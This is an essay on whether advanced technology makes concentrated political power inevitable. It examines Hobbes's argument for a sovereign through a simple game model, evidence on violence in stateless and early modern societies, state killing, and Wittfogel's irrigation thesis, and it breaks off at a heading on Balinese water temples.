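# Does advanced technology make concentrated power inevitable? Hobbes's argument for central control and the cases that test it

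## Two claims about technology and central power

Historians and political theorists have long debated how technology affects political power, and the question now has practical importance for the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the debate is about concentration of power. Power is concentrated when a few people or bodies can make decisions that bind everyone else, and everyone else can neither stop them nor remove them. A modern elected government has high state capacity (the ability to tax, enforce laws and carry out decisions) and reaches further into daily life than most medieval kings could, but its power is not concentrated in this sense as long as courts can block it and voters can dismiss it.

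Two claims dominate the debate, and writers often treat them as one. The *inevitability claim* is a prediction that sufficiently advanced technology will centralise political authority whatever people choose. The *Hobbesian argument* is that people or states who can destroy each other need a common power above them to be safe. It is named after Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who published *Leviathan* in 1651. If the argument is right, people have reason to build such a power, but they may not do so.

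Suppose someone on an island with two villages discovers an explosive that either village could use to wipe out the other in a night, and that no defence works. A Hobbesian would advise the villagers to set up one government over both villages and put it in charge of the explosive. If that is the only safe course, and the villagers refuse it and perish, the Hobbesian argument is true and the inevitability claim is false. Now suppose instead that the explosive is useless as a weapon but excellent for mining, and that the family with the only mine grows rich enough to hire every guard on the island. If the same would happen on any such island, the inevitability claim is true, even though nobody needed a ruler to be safe from the neighbours.

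Which of the two claims people accept affects what they should do. Someone who accepts only the prediction has no reason to welcome central power, and can at most try to influence who holds it and on what terms. People who accept only the Hobbesian argument have to try to establish a central power, and they could fail.

### How strong a prediction?

Taken strictly, the inevitability claim means that technology determines the political outcome, and that law, culture and choice make no lasting difference. Some well-known writers on technology came close to this view. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, by then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described them in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems. Lewis Mumford wrote that "the Machine" drives society, with humans as its cogs. Jacques Ellul wrote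 that people are under pressure to meet the demands of *la technique*, even when they seem to choose. Langdon Winner argued that nuclear power is a more authoritarian technology than wind or solar power, because it has to be developed centrally and guarded by a coercive apparatus. The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that a single world state must eventually form, partly because military technology is becoming more destructive.

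The social constructivists, a later generation of historians and sociologists, found this far too abstract. They studied how particular technologies came about and saw many dead ends and people with interests and ideas making decisions. Nobody could have known at the start what shape the bicycle or the aeroplane would take. By the time Dafoe began a doctorate at Cornell, in a department prominent in this work, the answer to questions about technology's large-scale effects was that determinism was a straw man that no serious scholar held.

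In a 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*, Dafoe tried to defend part of the determinists' case. He argued that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales, since researchers tend to find choice when they look closely at individual decisions and patterns that nobody chose when they look at centuries. Dafoe proposed military and economic competition as the mechanism that the long view had lacked.

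At first, a community can take up a new technology or ignore it, as it prefers. But every way of living needs resources to sustain itself and more to spread, so communities eventually compete for them. If one community uses the technology to gain an advantage, the others must either adopt it too or lose resources to that community. After enough rounds of competition, most of the remaining societies are adopters, whatever their members would have preferred. Historians had an old saying that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replied in the interview that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

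Wars are rare from year to year, which may explain why close-up studies miss the effect. Leaders who expect a threat adapt before it arrives, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of by crashing planes. Dafoe concedes that this makes the theory hard to test, because a critic can always attribute the same behaviour to an ideology of military greatness or of capitalism.

Dafoe's main case is Japan, where the pressure came from outside and at a known date. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about two and a half centuries, turned the country away from firearms. Dafoe says they gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the craft was lost, though some historians think the abandonment was much less complete. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated their cannon, and promised to return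 in a year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration. Its leaders sent people abroad to learn Western industry and, in 1871, replaced the feudal domains with prefectures under the central government.

The shoguns could hold back a technology inside Japan because they had power over every other lord. No one had power over both Japan and the United States, so the restriction lasted only until a stronger outsider decided to end it. Geography gave Japan more time. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a people on the steppes of Asia would have had far less.

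Statistical evidence supports the link between competition and adoption. *Technological Change and the International System* found that over the past two hundred years, states adopted new technologies faster when power among them was less concentrated. It also linked government policies that promote adoption to worry about growing international competition. This implies that the pressure to adopt should weaken as power becomes concentrated in fewer states. Dafoe also grants that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, though appeals to national security still influence domestic politics.

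The larger gap is in the step from adopting a technology to centralising political authority. Competition favours central rule only if centralised societies get more out of the technology than dispersed ones do, and that has to be shown case by case. Meiji Japan both adopted new technology and centralised authority. Dafoe's other example, Britain's electricity supply, is less clear. Britain long relied on local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought better suited to British ideas of democracy. It moved to a national grid when the cost of local supply became excessive, and Dafoe counts war among the pressures behind such changes. The grid centralised Britain's electricity supply, but voters could still remove the government.

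Many writers who worry about technology and power make a still weaker claim, that technology expands what rulers can do. Dafoe gives the example of the Parisian boulevards, which were straight and so made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. A government with such streets can still choose not to send in the cavalry. In *Tearing at the Seams*, Moritz von Knebel makes the related argument that democracy rests on an unusual set of conditions that technological change could remove. New tools can also expand what subjects can do to rulers. George Orwell thought in 1945 that cheap, simple weapons did this.

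These versions call for different evidence. A single society that fully adopted a technology and kept its power dispersed would refute the strict version. Refuting the version based on competition would require societies with dispersed power that competed successfully for a long time against centralised rivals with the same technology. Hardly any evidence could refute the claim that technology widens rulers' options, so it gives little reason to call concentrated power inevitable.

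### Levels at which power concentrates

Power can concentrate within a firm, within a state, among states or over the whole world, and a technology can concentrate it at one level while spreading it at another. In the Japanese case, Western weapons and industry helped to centralize authority in one government. They also spread power among states, since within several decades Japan could contest control of Asia with the United States and Britain.

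Factory machinery had a similarly mixed record. It put large numbers of workers under one employer's direction. Rose Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours problem profile, that it also shifted power from landowners to capitalists and towards the industrialising countries. A shift from one elite to another need not disperse power, but industrialisation also changed the lives of people who did not own the machines. In *AI and democracy*, the political scientist Carles Boix traces its political influence to changes in where people lived and what work they did, and to rising living standards.

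Competition between states can also produce different structures inside them. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* compares sparse systems of states with dense ones. In both, competition creates larger political units where independence is worth having. In sparse systems these are empires that leave much authority to their parts, while in dense systems they are centralised states. The number and size of political units therefore do not show how much each central government controls.

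The levels also matter for the Hobbesian argument. Even if a government keeps the peace among its citizens, its relations with other governments are anarchic, meaning that they have no common authority above them, though those relations may still be orderly. If mutual danger justifies a common power within a country, it might also justify one over all countries, perhaps depending on how dangerous the weapons are.

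Hadshar defines extreme concentration as a small number of people making all of the important decisions about the future, and observes that no institution has that much power today, not even the most powerful government in the world. A group that seized one government would therefore still be far from extreme concentration, which arguments about AI can overlook. But if that government were American or Chinese and also led in AI, Hadshar thinks the group might be able to go on to dominate the world.

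### How power is distributed in 2026

Hadshar's profile, first published in April 2025 and updated that December, gives a rough baseline in which no country earns more than a quarter of world output, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. The figures for 2026 are close to these, except that the United States' share is slightly more than a quarter. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses International Monetary Fund projections, puts it at $31.8 trillion out of $123.6 trillion, or 25.7%. Which country comes first depends on the measure. Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026) has the United States $11.2 trillion ahead of China at market exchange rates, but China 11.7 trillion international dollars ahead after adjusting for what money buys in each country.

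When Hadshar wrote, Walmart was the largest company, with revenue of $680 billion, or about 0.6% of world output. Amazon has since overtaken it, with revenue above $700 billion last year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon beats out Walmart for No. 1 company on Fortune 500* (2026). That is also about 0.6% of world output, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts at $118.2 trillion for 2025. This percentage overstates Amazon's share, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers, while output counts only the value it adds. Fortune (2026) equates the combined revenue of the 500 largest companies, $43.1 trillion, to more than a third of world output, which overstates their share for the same reason.

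Power is much less dispersed within states. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that rates political systems, estimates that 74% of people, about six billion, now live in autocracies and 26% in democracies, according to Democracy Without Borders. That 26% is roughly 2.1 billion people, which supports Hadshar's figure if "electoral democracies" includes liberal democracies, which also protect individual rights and limit the executive. About 600 million people live in liberal democracies, down from 1.2 billion in 2012, according to Our World in Data.

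Political power is becoming more concentrated. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* puts the share of people living in autocracies at 50% in 2005. Much of the rise since then comes from India, whose 1.4 billion people V-Dem now counts as living under autocracy, so the total depends heavily on how that one country is classified. The change has also reached the United States, a rich and long-established democracy. V-Dem describes a rapid concentration of powers in the presidency, and its measure of the legislature's ability to constrain the executive fell by a third in 2025 to its lowest level in over a century. V-Dem's measures of American elections have so far held steady.

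These numbers don't establish that technology is the cause. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute observes that computing and democracy advanced together for computing's first half-century but have diverged since. That pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that computers have a fixed political effect. It is consistent with the view that their effect depends on who uses them and under what pressures.

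### Questions for each case

The cases that follow run from ancient irrigation to the most capable AI models, and each has to answer the same questions:

1. Did the technology centralise authority, and at which level? A ruler who already held power before the technology arrived is weak evidence that the technology created it.
2. Did safety require central authority? Here the comparison is with the other arrangements open to people at the time, including mutual restraint, in which several parties bind and check each other with no single ruler above them.
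3. What decided the outcome? The answer may lie in the technology itself, for instance its cost or the ease of copying it, or in competition, geography, existing institutions or deliberate choice.

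## Hobbes's argument for a single sovereign, and the evidence on violence

*Leviathan* appeared at the end of nearly a decade of civil war in England. Hobbes wanted to show why people should accept a *sovereign* even when they dislike what it does. A sovereign is a person or body whose commands are final and who has the force to back them. He starts from life without a common power able to enforce peace, a condition his readers call the *state of nature*. The argument runs through chapters 13 to 18, and a reader can object at almost any step.

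### From equal danger to one ruler

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people's differences in strength and intelligence are too small to make anyone safe. The weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or with the help of others who feel the same danger. His argument relies on this equal vulnerability, which depends partly on the weapons people have. Nick Bostrom's modern version of the argument concerns weapons that almost anyone could make. Equality also makes people hopeful. When two people want something they cannot share, each thinks they have a fair chance of getting it, and they become enemies.

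Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, "diffidence" (his word for distrust), and glory, which makes people fight over trifles such as a word or a smile. Distrust is the most important to his argument because it can lead even people who would rather be left alone to fight. A farmer who plants, builds and stores a crop has to expect that others may join forces and take it, perhaps along with the farmer's life. Waiting for them is dangerous, so the most reasonable protection is what Hobbes calls anticipation, mastering as many other people as possible, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. Because a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake and carry it further than their safety requires, even those who would be content within modest bounds cannot survive for long by defence alone.

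For Hobbes, war need not involve much fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. As long as people know that others are ready to fight, nobody has reason to farm, build or trade for the future, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He doubts that the whole world ever lived this way, but as evidence for his account he cites the native peoples of America, as he imagined them, the way people live once a civil war breaks out, and his reader's habit of locking doors even in a country that has laws and police. Kings are in the same state of war with each other, though their subjects suffer less from it.

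Commentators disagree about how selfish Hobbes thought people were. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Contract Theory* attributes psychological egoism to him, the view that people only ever act in their own interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* reports that scholars now widely reject that reading. Hobbes's step from distrust to attack holds on either reading, because a mother who fears for her children has the same reason to strike first as a man who fears for himself.

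Fear of death also inclines people to peace, and reason suggests terms. In chapter 14 Hobbes proposes that people give up their unlimited freedom if others will do the same. But whoever keeps the terms first is exposed to anyone who does not, and "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In chapter 17 Hobbes rejects several remedies short of a sovereign. A small league is not secure, because a few extra fighters can give the other side victory. People in a large crowd hinder one another if each follows their own judgement, and those who unite under a commander for one war fall out once the enemy has gone. Bees and ants manage without a government, but they don't compete for honour or think themselves better able to govern than the others.

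So everyone must agree with everyone else to give up the right of self-government to one man or one assembly, and to treat whatever that ruler does as their own act. The sovereign is not a party to this agreement. In chapter 18 Hobbes concludes that a sovereign who has promised nothing cannot break a promise, so subjects can never claim that the sovereign has forfeited the right to rule. If they could, somebody would have to judge the claim, and with no judge above both sides, they would be back to fighting.

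In the same chapter, Hobbes argues that the sovereign's main powers must stay together. A ruler who gives away the army cannot enforce the courts' judgements, and one who gives away taxation cannot pay the army. Hobbes also includes control over what people may teach among these powers, because opinions start rebellions. The ruler can give others lesser powers, such as coining money. Hobbes took his proof from the recent civil war. He thought England would not have split into opposing armies if most people had not first come to believe that King, Lords and Commons shared the main powers.

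This is concentration of power on purpose, whether the sovereign is a king or an assembly.

### When does striking first pay?

A small game shows which parts of the argument its conclusion depends on. Two neighbours each decide whether to wait or to strike, without knowing what the other will do. If both wait, each gets 4. If one strikes while the other waits, the striker gets 3 and the victim 0. If both strike, each gets 1. Both neighbours prefer peace (4) to a successful conquest (3), so neither is a predator.

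Let *p* be the chance that the other strikes. Waiting is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average and striking is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, so striking is better when *p* is greater than 1/2. Two people who both prefer peace will therefore fight if each thinks the other will probably attack. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does.

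Suppose surprise becomes deadlier, so that a victim caught waiting gets −6. The threshold falls to 1/8. If one person in six loves conquest and always strikes, and nobody can tell who, the peaceful majority will strike too, though they would have waited under the original payoffs. They may strike even without any real conquerors. Even if Ann is certain that Ben is peaceful, she should strike if she believes he puts the chance of her attacking above 1/8, because she must then expect him to strike.

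Finally, let open war become terrible too, so that both neighbours get −5 if both strike. The threshold goes back up to 1/2.

| | Ordinary raid | Deadly surprise | Deadly war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| Strike a neighbour who waits | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait while the neighbour strikes | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Both strike | 1 each | 1 each | −5 each |
| Striking pays if the chance of attack exceeds | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
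| Penalty for striking that keeps the peace | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The threshold is 1/(1 + *b*), where *b* is how much better it is to meet an attack with an attack than to be caught waiting. The 1s are what a striker loses by attacking a neighbour who would have waited, which is the same in all three cases. The value of *b* is 1 in the ordinary raid, 7 when only surprise is deadly, and 1 again when all war is deadly. First-strike advantage, broadly how much better it is to attack first than to be attacked first, affects the threshold only through *b*. Destructiveness alone does not make people more afraid of waiting. When all war is deadly, both neighbours stand to lose far more than in the ordinary raid, but they have no more reason to strike because *b* is the same.

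The game represents a sovereign as a penalty for striking. A penalty equal to *b* makes a person who is certain of being attacked indifferent between striking and waiting, and the slightest doubt then favours waiting. That penalty is 1 in the ordinary raid and the deadly war, and 7 in the deadly surprise. Smaller penalties still help. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold in the deadly surprise from 1/8 to 1/2. Unreliable penalties have to be harsher, so if half of all attackers escape punishment, the 7 becomes 14.

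How powerful a ruler people need therefore depends on their weapons and defences. If walls and locks raise the victim's result from −6 to 0, they reduce the necessary penalty from 7 to 1, which a village court might be able to impose. The exception is someone who loves conquest and values a successful attack above peace. Only a penalty or a defence that makes the attack fail will help against such a person, because reassurance has no effect on them.

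### Objections to an undivided sovereign

Neighbours usually meet again, so someone who strikes today may face years of retaliation. That prospect acts as a penalty without anyone having to administer it. Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, explored this idea in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) through tournaments in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperated first and then copied the other player's last move. Peter Leeson, an economist at George Mason University, has written for Cato Unbound about two rougher examples, pirate crews that had constitutions and bandit traders in nineteenth-century Africa who developed ways of giving credit, both without a state to back them.

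A Hobbesian can answer that repeated dealings keep the peace only if the victim survives the attack, knows who made it and can hit back. In the ordinary raid, taking one blow without replying lowers the victim's payoff by 1, and a single later round of peace instead of war raises it by 3. In the deadly surprise, the blow lowers the payoff by 7, so it takes three peaceful rounds to make up the loss, and a victim who dies has no later rounds. Repeated dealings therefore work worst against the deadly surprise attacks that Hobbes feared most. They also work less well in large populations, where people often deal with strangers.

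Another difficulty is how a sovereign could come about. People in the state of nature would have to keep an agreement to set up a sovereign, but if they can keep agreements, they seem not to need a ruler. *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, calls it strange that Hobbes, of all people, says so little about how the words of the covenant turn into force.

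The philosopher Jean Hampton proposed a solution in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). She argued that choosing a ruler is mainly a problem of coordination. Almost everyone prefers some ruler to war, so each person has reason to back whichever candidate the others will back, and no one has to keep a promise against their own interest. But a ruler who gains power this way keeps it only while enough people find obedience worthwhile. *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) summarises her criticism that Hobbes wanted subjects to hand over all their rights, as a slave does to a master, but his own psychology and ethics leave them a right of self-defence that they cannot hand over. In chapter 14 Hobbes himself says that a promise not to defend oneself against force is void. People who may judge for themselves when their lives are in danger may also judge when to stop obeying,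 so on Hampton's reading the ruler is an agent they have hired and can dismiss.

A Hobbesian would reply that a condemned man's right to resist the hangman is not a right to organise a revolt, and that very few subjects face the hangman at any one time. Dismissing a ruler also requires subjects to act together, and nobody wants to be the only rebel. This difficulty helps to explain why hated rulers last, but it does not show that their subjects have agreed to absolute power.

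In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that an absolute ruler remains in the state of nature with his own subjects, because he is the judge in every quarrel they have with him. Locke wrote that a person exposed to the arbitrary will of one man who commands a hundred thousand is in more danger than a person exposed to a hundred thousand men who each act alone. He concluded that a government holds its power on trust and that the people may take it back. The same danger exists in the game, where a ruler who can make any attacker lose 7 can also make anyone else lose 7.

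Hobbes anticipated this objection in chapter 18, where he argues that any power strong enough to protect people is strong enough to hurt them, whatever the form of government. He thinks the worst a government does is barely noticeable beside the horrors of civil war, and that a ruler has little to gain from weak subjects because his own strength comes from theirs. He would also ask Locke who decides whether the ruler has broken the trust.

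Much of this dispute is over facts, such as how much harm the worst rulers do and whether divided powers lead to civil war. On the second point, England's later history is evidence against Hobbes. After the revolution of 1688, King, Lords and Commons shared the main powers, including control over taxes and the standing army, and England has not had a civil war on the scale of the 1640s since.

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson build a general theory on cases like this one. They distinguish an absent Leviathan, where there is hardly any state, a despotic one, which ordinary people cannot control, and a shackled one, where state and society are both strong and check each other. They argue that liberty survives only under a shackled Leviathan, and that state and society must each keep gaining strength to match the other. In Athens, one of their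 early examples, reformers made the state more capable, and citizens gained the power to vote to banish any politician for ten years. Hobbes treats the ability to protect people and freedom from their control as inseparable, but a shackled Leviathan can protect people while remaining under their control.

The corridor is narrow, though, as Acemoglu and Robinson concede in their title. Many societies never enter it, and others have left it. A Hobbesian can add that evenly matched parties may still fight over who has final authority, as the American states did in 1861. But Hobbes said that divided power could not last, and in several countries it has lasted for centuries. Anyone arguing for an undivided sovereign therefore has to show that it is better than mutual restraint.

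### Violence in societies without states

Hobbes also made the empirical claim that people without a common power live in constant danger of violent death. In *War Before Civilization* (1996), the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley collected evidence for a similar claim from burial sites and anthropologists' records. The psychologist Steven Pinker extended this work in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). In his sample of 27 stateless societies, war killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 each year, compared with roughly 140 in twentieth-century Germany, including both world wars. Pinker concluded that "chronic raiding and feuding characterize life in a state of nature" (quoted in Scientific American, *New study of foragers undermines claim that war has deep evolutionary roots*).

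The study behind that headline was *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, by the anthropologists Fry and Söderberg (2013). They took 21 societies of mobile foragers from a standard cross-cultural sample, left out peoples with horses or permanent settlements, and used the oldest good records for each. The records contained 148 lethal events. Lone individuals carried out more than half of them, and Fry and Söderberg traced almost two-thirds to accidents, disputes between families and other causes short of war. They concluded that most of the killings were homicides and that only a minority were acts of war. The economist Samuel Bowles, whose work they had criticised, objected in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013) that he had been answering a different question and so had never made two claims they attributed to him.

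Hobbes's argument depends on how often people are killed, and hardly at all on whether a killing counts as war or murder. It applies even to a man who kills a rival over a personal quarrel. Fry and Söderberg's breakdown of 148 deaths by type does not give a rate. Their result is evidence against the view that early humans were constantly at war as groups, but it leaves open whether a forager was more likely to be killed than a citizen of a state.

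Skeletons can give something closer to a rate of violence. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* (2023) combines records of 2,363 Neolithic skeletons from six regions. On average, about 11% had head injuries, and 3.2% had injuries that killed them. The share with lethal injuries ranged from 0.5% in northern Spain to 5% in Britain. These are minimum figures, because an arrow through the stomach often leaves no mark on bone.

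Some individual sites appear much more violent. *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene* (Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the remains of 61 people from the cemetery of Jebel Sahaba in the Nile valley, who died towards the end of the last ice age, and found over 100 injuries that earlier researchers had missed. Sites like this raise the averages in lists such as Keeley's and Pinker's, and the anthropologist Brian Ferguson has criticised Pinker for relying on a selection of unusually violent cases. Anthropologists' records have a different problem, because many of the peoples they describe had already encountered traders, settlers and guns.

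On the coast of the Atacama Desert in northern Chile, fishing and hunting communities lived for 10,000 years without highly centralised power. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* (2023) describes violence there as endemic and attributes it to the lack of central power. That may be part of the explanation, but lethal violence rose sharply partway through the period and stayed high, while the political arrangements remained much the same. Something else must have caused the rise, possibly competition with farmers in neighbouring valleys.

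In *The State of Nature, Prehistory and Mythmaking* (2024), the philosopher Karl Widerquist and the anthropologist Grant McCall use the name "Hobbesian hypothesis" for the assumption that everyone is better off under a state than without one. They say that the assumption is false and that philosophers constantly rely on it but seldom state or defend it. Showing that people are better off on average is not enough, in their view, because an argument that everyone has reason to accept the state must hold for its poorest subjects too. They devote a chapter of their earlier book, *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (2017), to the claim that stateless life is more violent.

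The evidence suggests that people in stateless societies were, on average, much more likely to die by violence than people in a peaceful modern country, though rates varied widely among these societies. The least violent ones show that the absence of a ruler does not by itself produce a war of all against all. Mobile foragers may also be a poor test of Hobbes's argument, since they own little worth stealing and can walk away from a dangerous neighbour, while Hobbes's farmer had property to lose and could not easily leave. Works in Progress' *The prehistoric psychopath* suggests another way to reconcile the findings, which is that most of our ancestors avoided conflict, but this left them vulnerable to a violent few. Hobbes made a similar remark about people who enjoy conquest. As in the game, whether everyone else then arms and attacks depends on how dangerous it is to wait.

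### Homicide in Europe as states grew

Europe offers a different kind of test, because its states left court records as they grew stronger over several centuries. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, Eisner (2003) combined about 390 local estimates of homicide from more than ninety publications with modern national statistics. He found an average of 32 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries and 41 in the fifteenth. The rate then fell to 19 in the sixteenth century, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth.

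The killings would have looked familiar to Hobbes, since most came from fights between men, often over an insult. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an honourable manslaughter, and Oechen paid a fine and went on living respectably. During the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, rulers and judges across Europe took over such cases from the families and began to punish killers as criminals. A Hobbesian would expect roughly this change before a fall in violence.

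The homicide rates are uncertain, however. *Hard numbers*, a critique by a group of historians who re-examined Eisner's database, shows how much the rates depend on which years are counted and which population estimates are used. Oxford's rate of 110 per 100,000 in the 1340s rests on four years of coroners' records from a town of about 6,000 people, which means six or seven killings a year. The original researcher had left out two years with fewer deaths, assuming that their records were incomplete. Nuremberg's average falls from 20 in Eisner's database to 7.5 if one includes years in which the city recorded other crimes but no homicides. Newer population estimates for Sussex in the late sixteenth century are nearly four times the old ones and cut its homicide rate from 10.1 to 3.0.

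Other errors may understate the decline. In early modern Amsterdam perhaps only one homicide in ten brought a suspect to court, so medieval court records probably miss many killings. Medicine, however, makes the decline look larger than it was. In nineteenth-century New York about half of homicide victims lived for more than a day, and modern hospitals could have saved most of those. Even so, half the medieval rate of 32 is still more than eleven times the twentieth-century rate. *Hard numbers* rejects the idea of a steady fall since the Middle Ages, but it too accepts that violence declined in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in the places with the best records. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term*, updated in October 2026, still relies on Eisner's estimates for the earlier centuries.

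The decline may be real, at least from about 1600, but Eisner doubts that stronger states caused it. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which were a loose association of largely independent units, and in England, which had a small bureaucracy and few soldiers. Italian cities remained violent despite having large police forces, with one officer for every 145 to 800 inhabitants. Eisner's average homicide rate for the sixteenth century is 47 for Italy and 7 for England. He suggests that trust in the state mattered more than its ability to coerce, since northern Europeans increasingly regarded their governments as legitimate and Italians did not.

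Sweden is harder to interpret. Homicide there fell steeply from about 1620, and Eisner cites historians who found no increase in state intervention to explain the fall and pointed to the teaching of the Lutheran church. But *Hard numbers* describes, in a different context, how the Swedish crown set up courts of appeal between 1614 and 1634 that took the final say over death sentences away from local courts. That looks like a Hobbesian reform at about the right time, though the new courts also changed how officials recorded killings.

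The rise in violence in the late twentieth century also counts against a simple link between state power and safety. Eisner's *Modernity Strikes Back* describes this rise, which ran from about 1960 to 1990 across the Western world, and attributes it to changing ideals of how to live. Western governments of that period had far more money, police and records than those of 1900. A state able to enforce the law may well be necessary for the very low rates of modern Europe, but nothing in Eisner's series suggests that its power has to be undivided. England's rate fell from about 4 in the late seventeenth century to about 1 in the late eighteenth, under a government whose powers were divided in much the way Hobbes warned against.

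### When the government is the danger

Somalia lost its government in 1991, when rebels overthrew the dictator Siad Barre, and for many years nothing effective replaced it. *Better off stateless* (Leeson 2007) compared the last years of Barre's rule with the early 2000s and found that Somalis were better off without a government on nearly all of 18 development indicators. Leeson argued that Barre's government had preyed on its people so heavily that its collapse left room for progress.

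Comparing Somalia before and after its government collapsed cannot separate the effects of the collapse from improvements that were happening everywhere, such as cheaper medicine. Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh partly addressed this problem in *Somalia after state collapse* by comparing Somalia with other African countries, and found that its economic performance had also improved relative to theirs. They described how Somalis maintained basic law and order and a working currency without a state.

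Both comparisons concern living standards more than safety. Leeson's also leaves out the early 1990s, when civil war and famine killed very large numbers of Somalis. Hobbes would have pointed to those years. Later, clans and customary law settled many disputes, so Somalis were not living as isolated individuals. The case still shows that a bad enough government can be worse than none, a claim that Hobbes denied and that Locke's argument relies on.

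The political scientist Rudolph Rummel tried to count the unarmed people that governments have killed. He called such killing democide, a term that covers genocide, executions, and deaths in forced labour and in famines that a government deliberately caused. His total for most of the twentieth century was 169 million. On his University of Hawaii site, *20th Century Democide*, he later raised the figure for the whole century from 174 million to 262 million. He had added 38 million deaths in Mao's famine, which he had previously left out, and 50 million deaths in the colonies.

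Those revisions show how much the total depends on definitions. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff admired Rummel's work, but her assessment of his career repeats her earlier complaint that he nearly always chose figures close to the highest guesses. She grants that nobody could get such data exactly right. Rummel's definition also includes killings by rebels and warlords who control territory, which a Hobbesian would blame on the lack of a sovereign. Many other victims, including most of Nazi Germany's, were conquered foreigners and not the killers' own subjects.

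Rummel's figure of 262 million deaths can still be compared with the others. The world's population averaged about three billion over the century, so his figure comes to roughly 85 deaths per 100,000 people a year. That is some sixty times Eisner's homicide rate for twentieth-century Europe, and about a sixth of Pinker's average for war in stateless societies. On these numbers, the averages support Hobbes, but the worst cases do not. Harff's lower estimate for Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge is 1.2 million dead in four years, out of about seven million people. That is over 4,000 per 100,000 a year, about eight times Pinker's stateless average.

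Rummel's explanation was that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely". Harff thinks this is too simple, and calls a regime's power "a permissive condition, not a root cause". Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states in the world, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy in 1989 and 1990, when its military squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 members and suspected supporters of a rebel party. According to the research she reviews, mass killing is more likely after an abrupt change of power, in civil wars where the government faces a serious armed challenge, and under leaders whose ideology excludes part of the population.

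That list gives Hobbes some support, since two of the three conditions arise when people are fighting over who is sovereign. But the famine deaths that Rummel added for China do not fit Hobbes's argument. When the famine struck in 1959, the Communist Party had governed the mainland for ten years and had no armed rival there, and nobody outside its leadership could overrule its grain policy.

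## Irrigation and the first states

Hobbes argued that people need a ruler because they are a danger to one another. In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), Karl Wittfogel, a German-American historian of China, traced despotism to the need for water, arguing that large irrigation works had given rise to the most concentrated power of the ancient world.

Wittfogel's argument begins with dry land beside a big river, where there is too little rain to feed many people. A large population there needs canals, and often dykes against floods as well. A family can dig a ditch, but a main canal takes thousands of workers, who must all come in the same season and need food while they dig. Somebody has to plan the work, summon the labourers, share out the water and have the silt cleared every year. This work creates a body of officials who keep lists of people and stores of grain. They can use the same lists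 to raise workers for a palace or soldiers for an army, and no landowner or priesthood outside the government is strong enough to resist them. The ruler who commands them becomes a despot, because farmers who depend on the ruler's water cannot risk a revolt. Wittfogel's examples included Egypt, Mesopotamia, India, China and the early civilisations of Mexico and the Andes.

Wittfogel's version of the inevitability claim is conditional. He expected despotism to follow once a farming society came to depend on large waterworks. He set apart places such as Japan, where the terrain kept irrigation works small and local, and he accepted that people living beside a suitable river might choose not to build canals at all.

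### Which came first, the state or the canal?

Archaeologists objected that states appeared before large-scale irrigation. Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2012), who are otherwise somewhat sympathetic to Wittfogel, accept in their working paper *Irrigation and Autocracy* that the gap was centuries or even millennia. The city of Uruk in southern Iraq, for example, had public buildings by about 3900 BCE, according to Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2022) in *The Economic Origins of Government*, but their map of the region around 3100 BCE shows no canals in the south. Uruk's first officials therefore cannot have owed their positions to canals. Causation may even have run the other way, since a strong government is better able to build big canals.

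Critics also questioned whether central officials ran the canals. Near the Mesopotamian city of Lagash, a temple, several professional groups and some individuals shared a canal and maintained it themselves, while the state coordinated their work. Critics of Wittfogel often cite Egypt's local control of water too, but Bentzen and colleagues think it may be a sign of central strength. Egyptian officials could predict the harvest from the height of the Nile flood and set taxes in advance. A government that knows what each district owes can leave the daily work to local landlords and punish those who pay too little.

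### Balinese water temples

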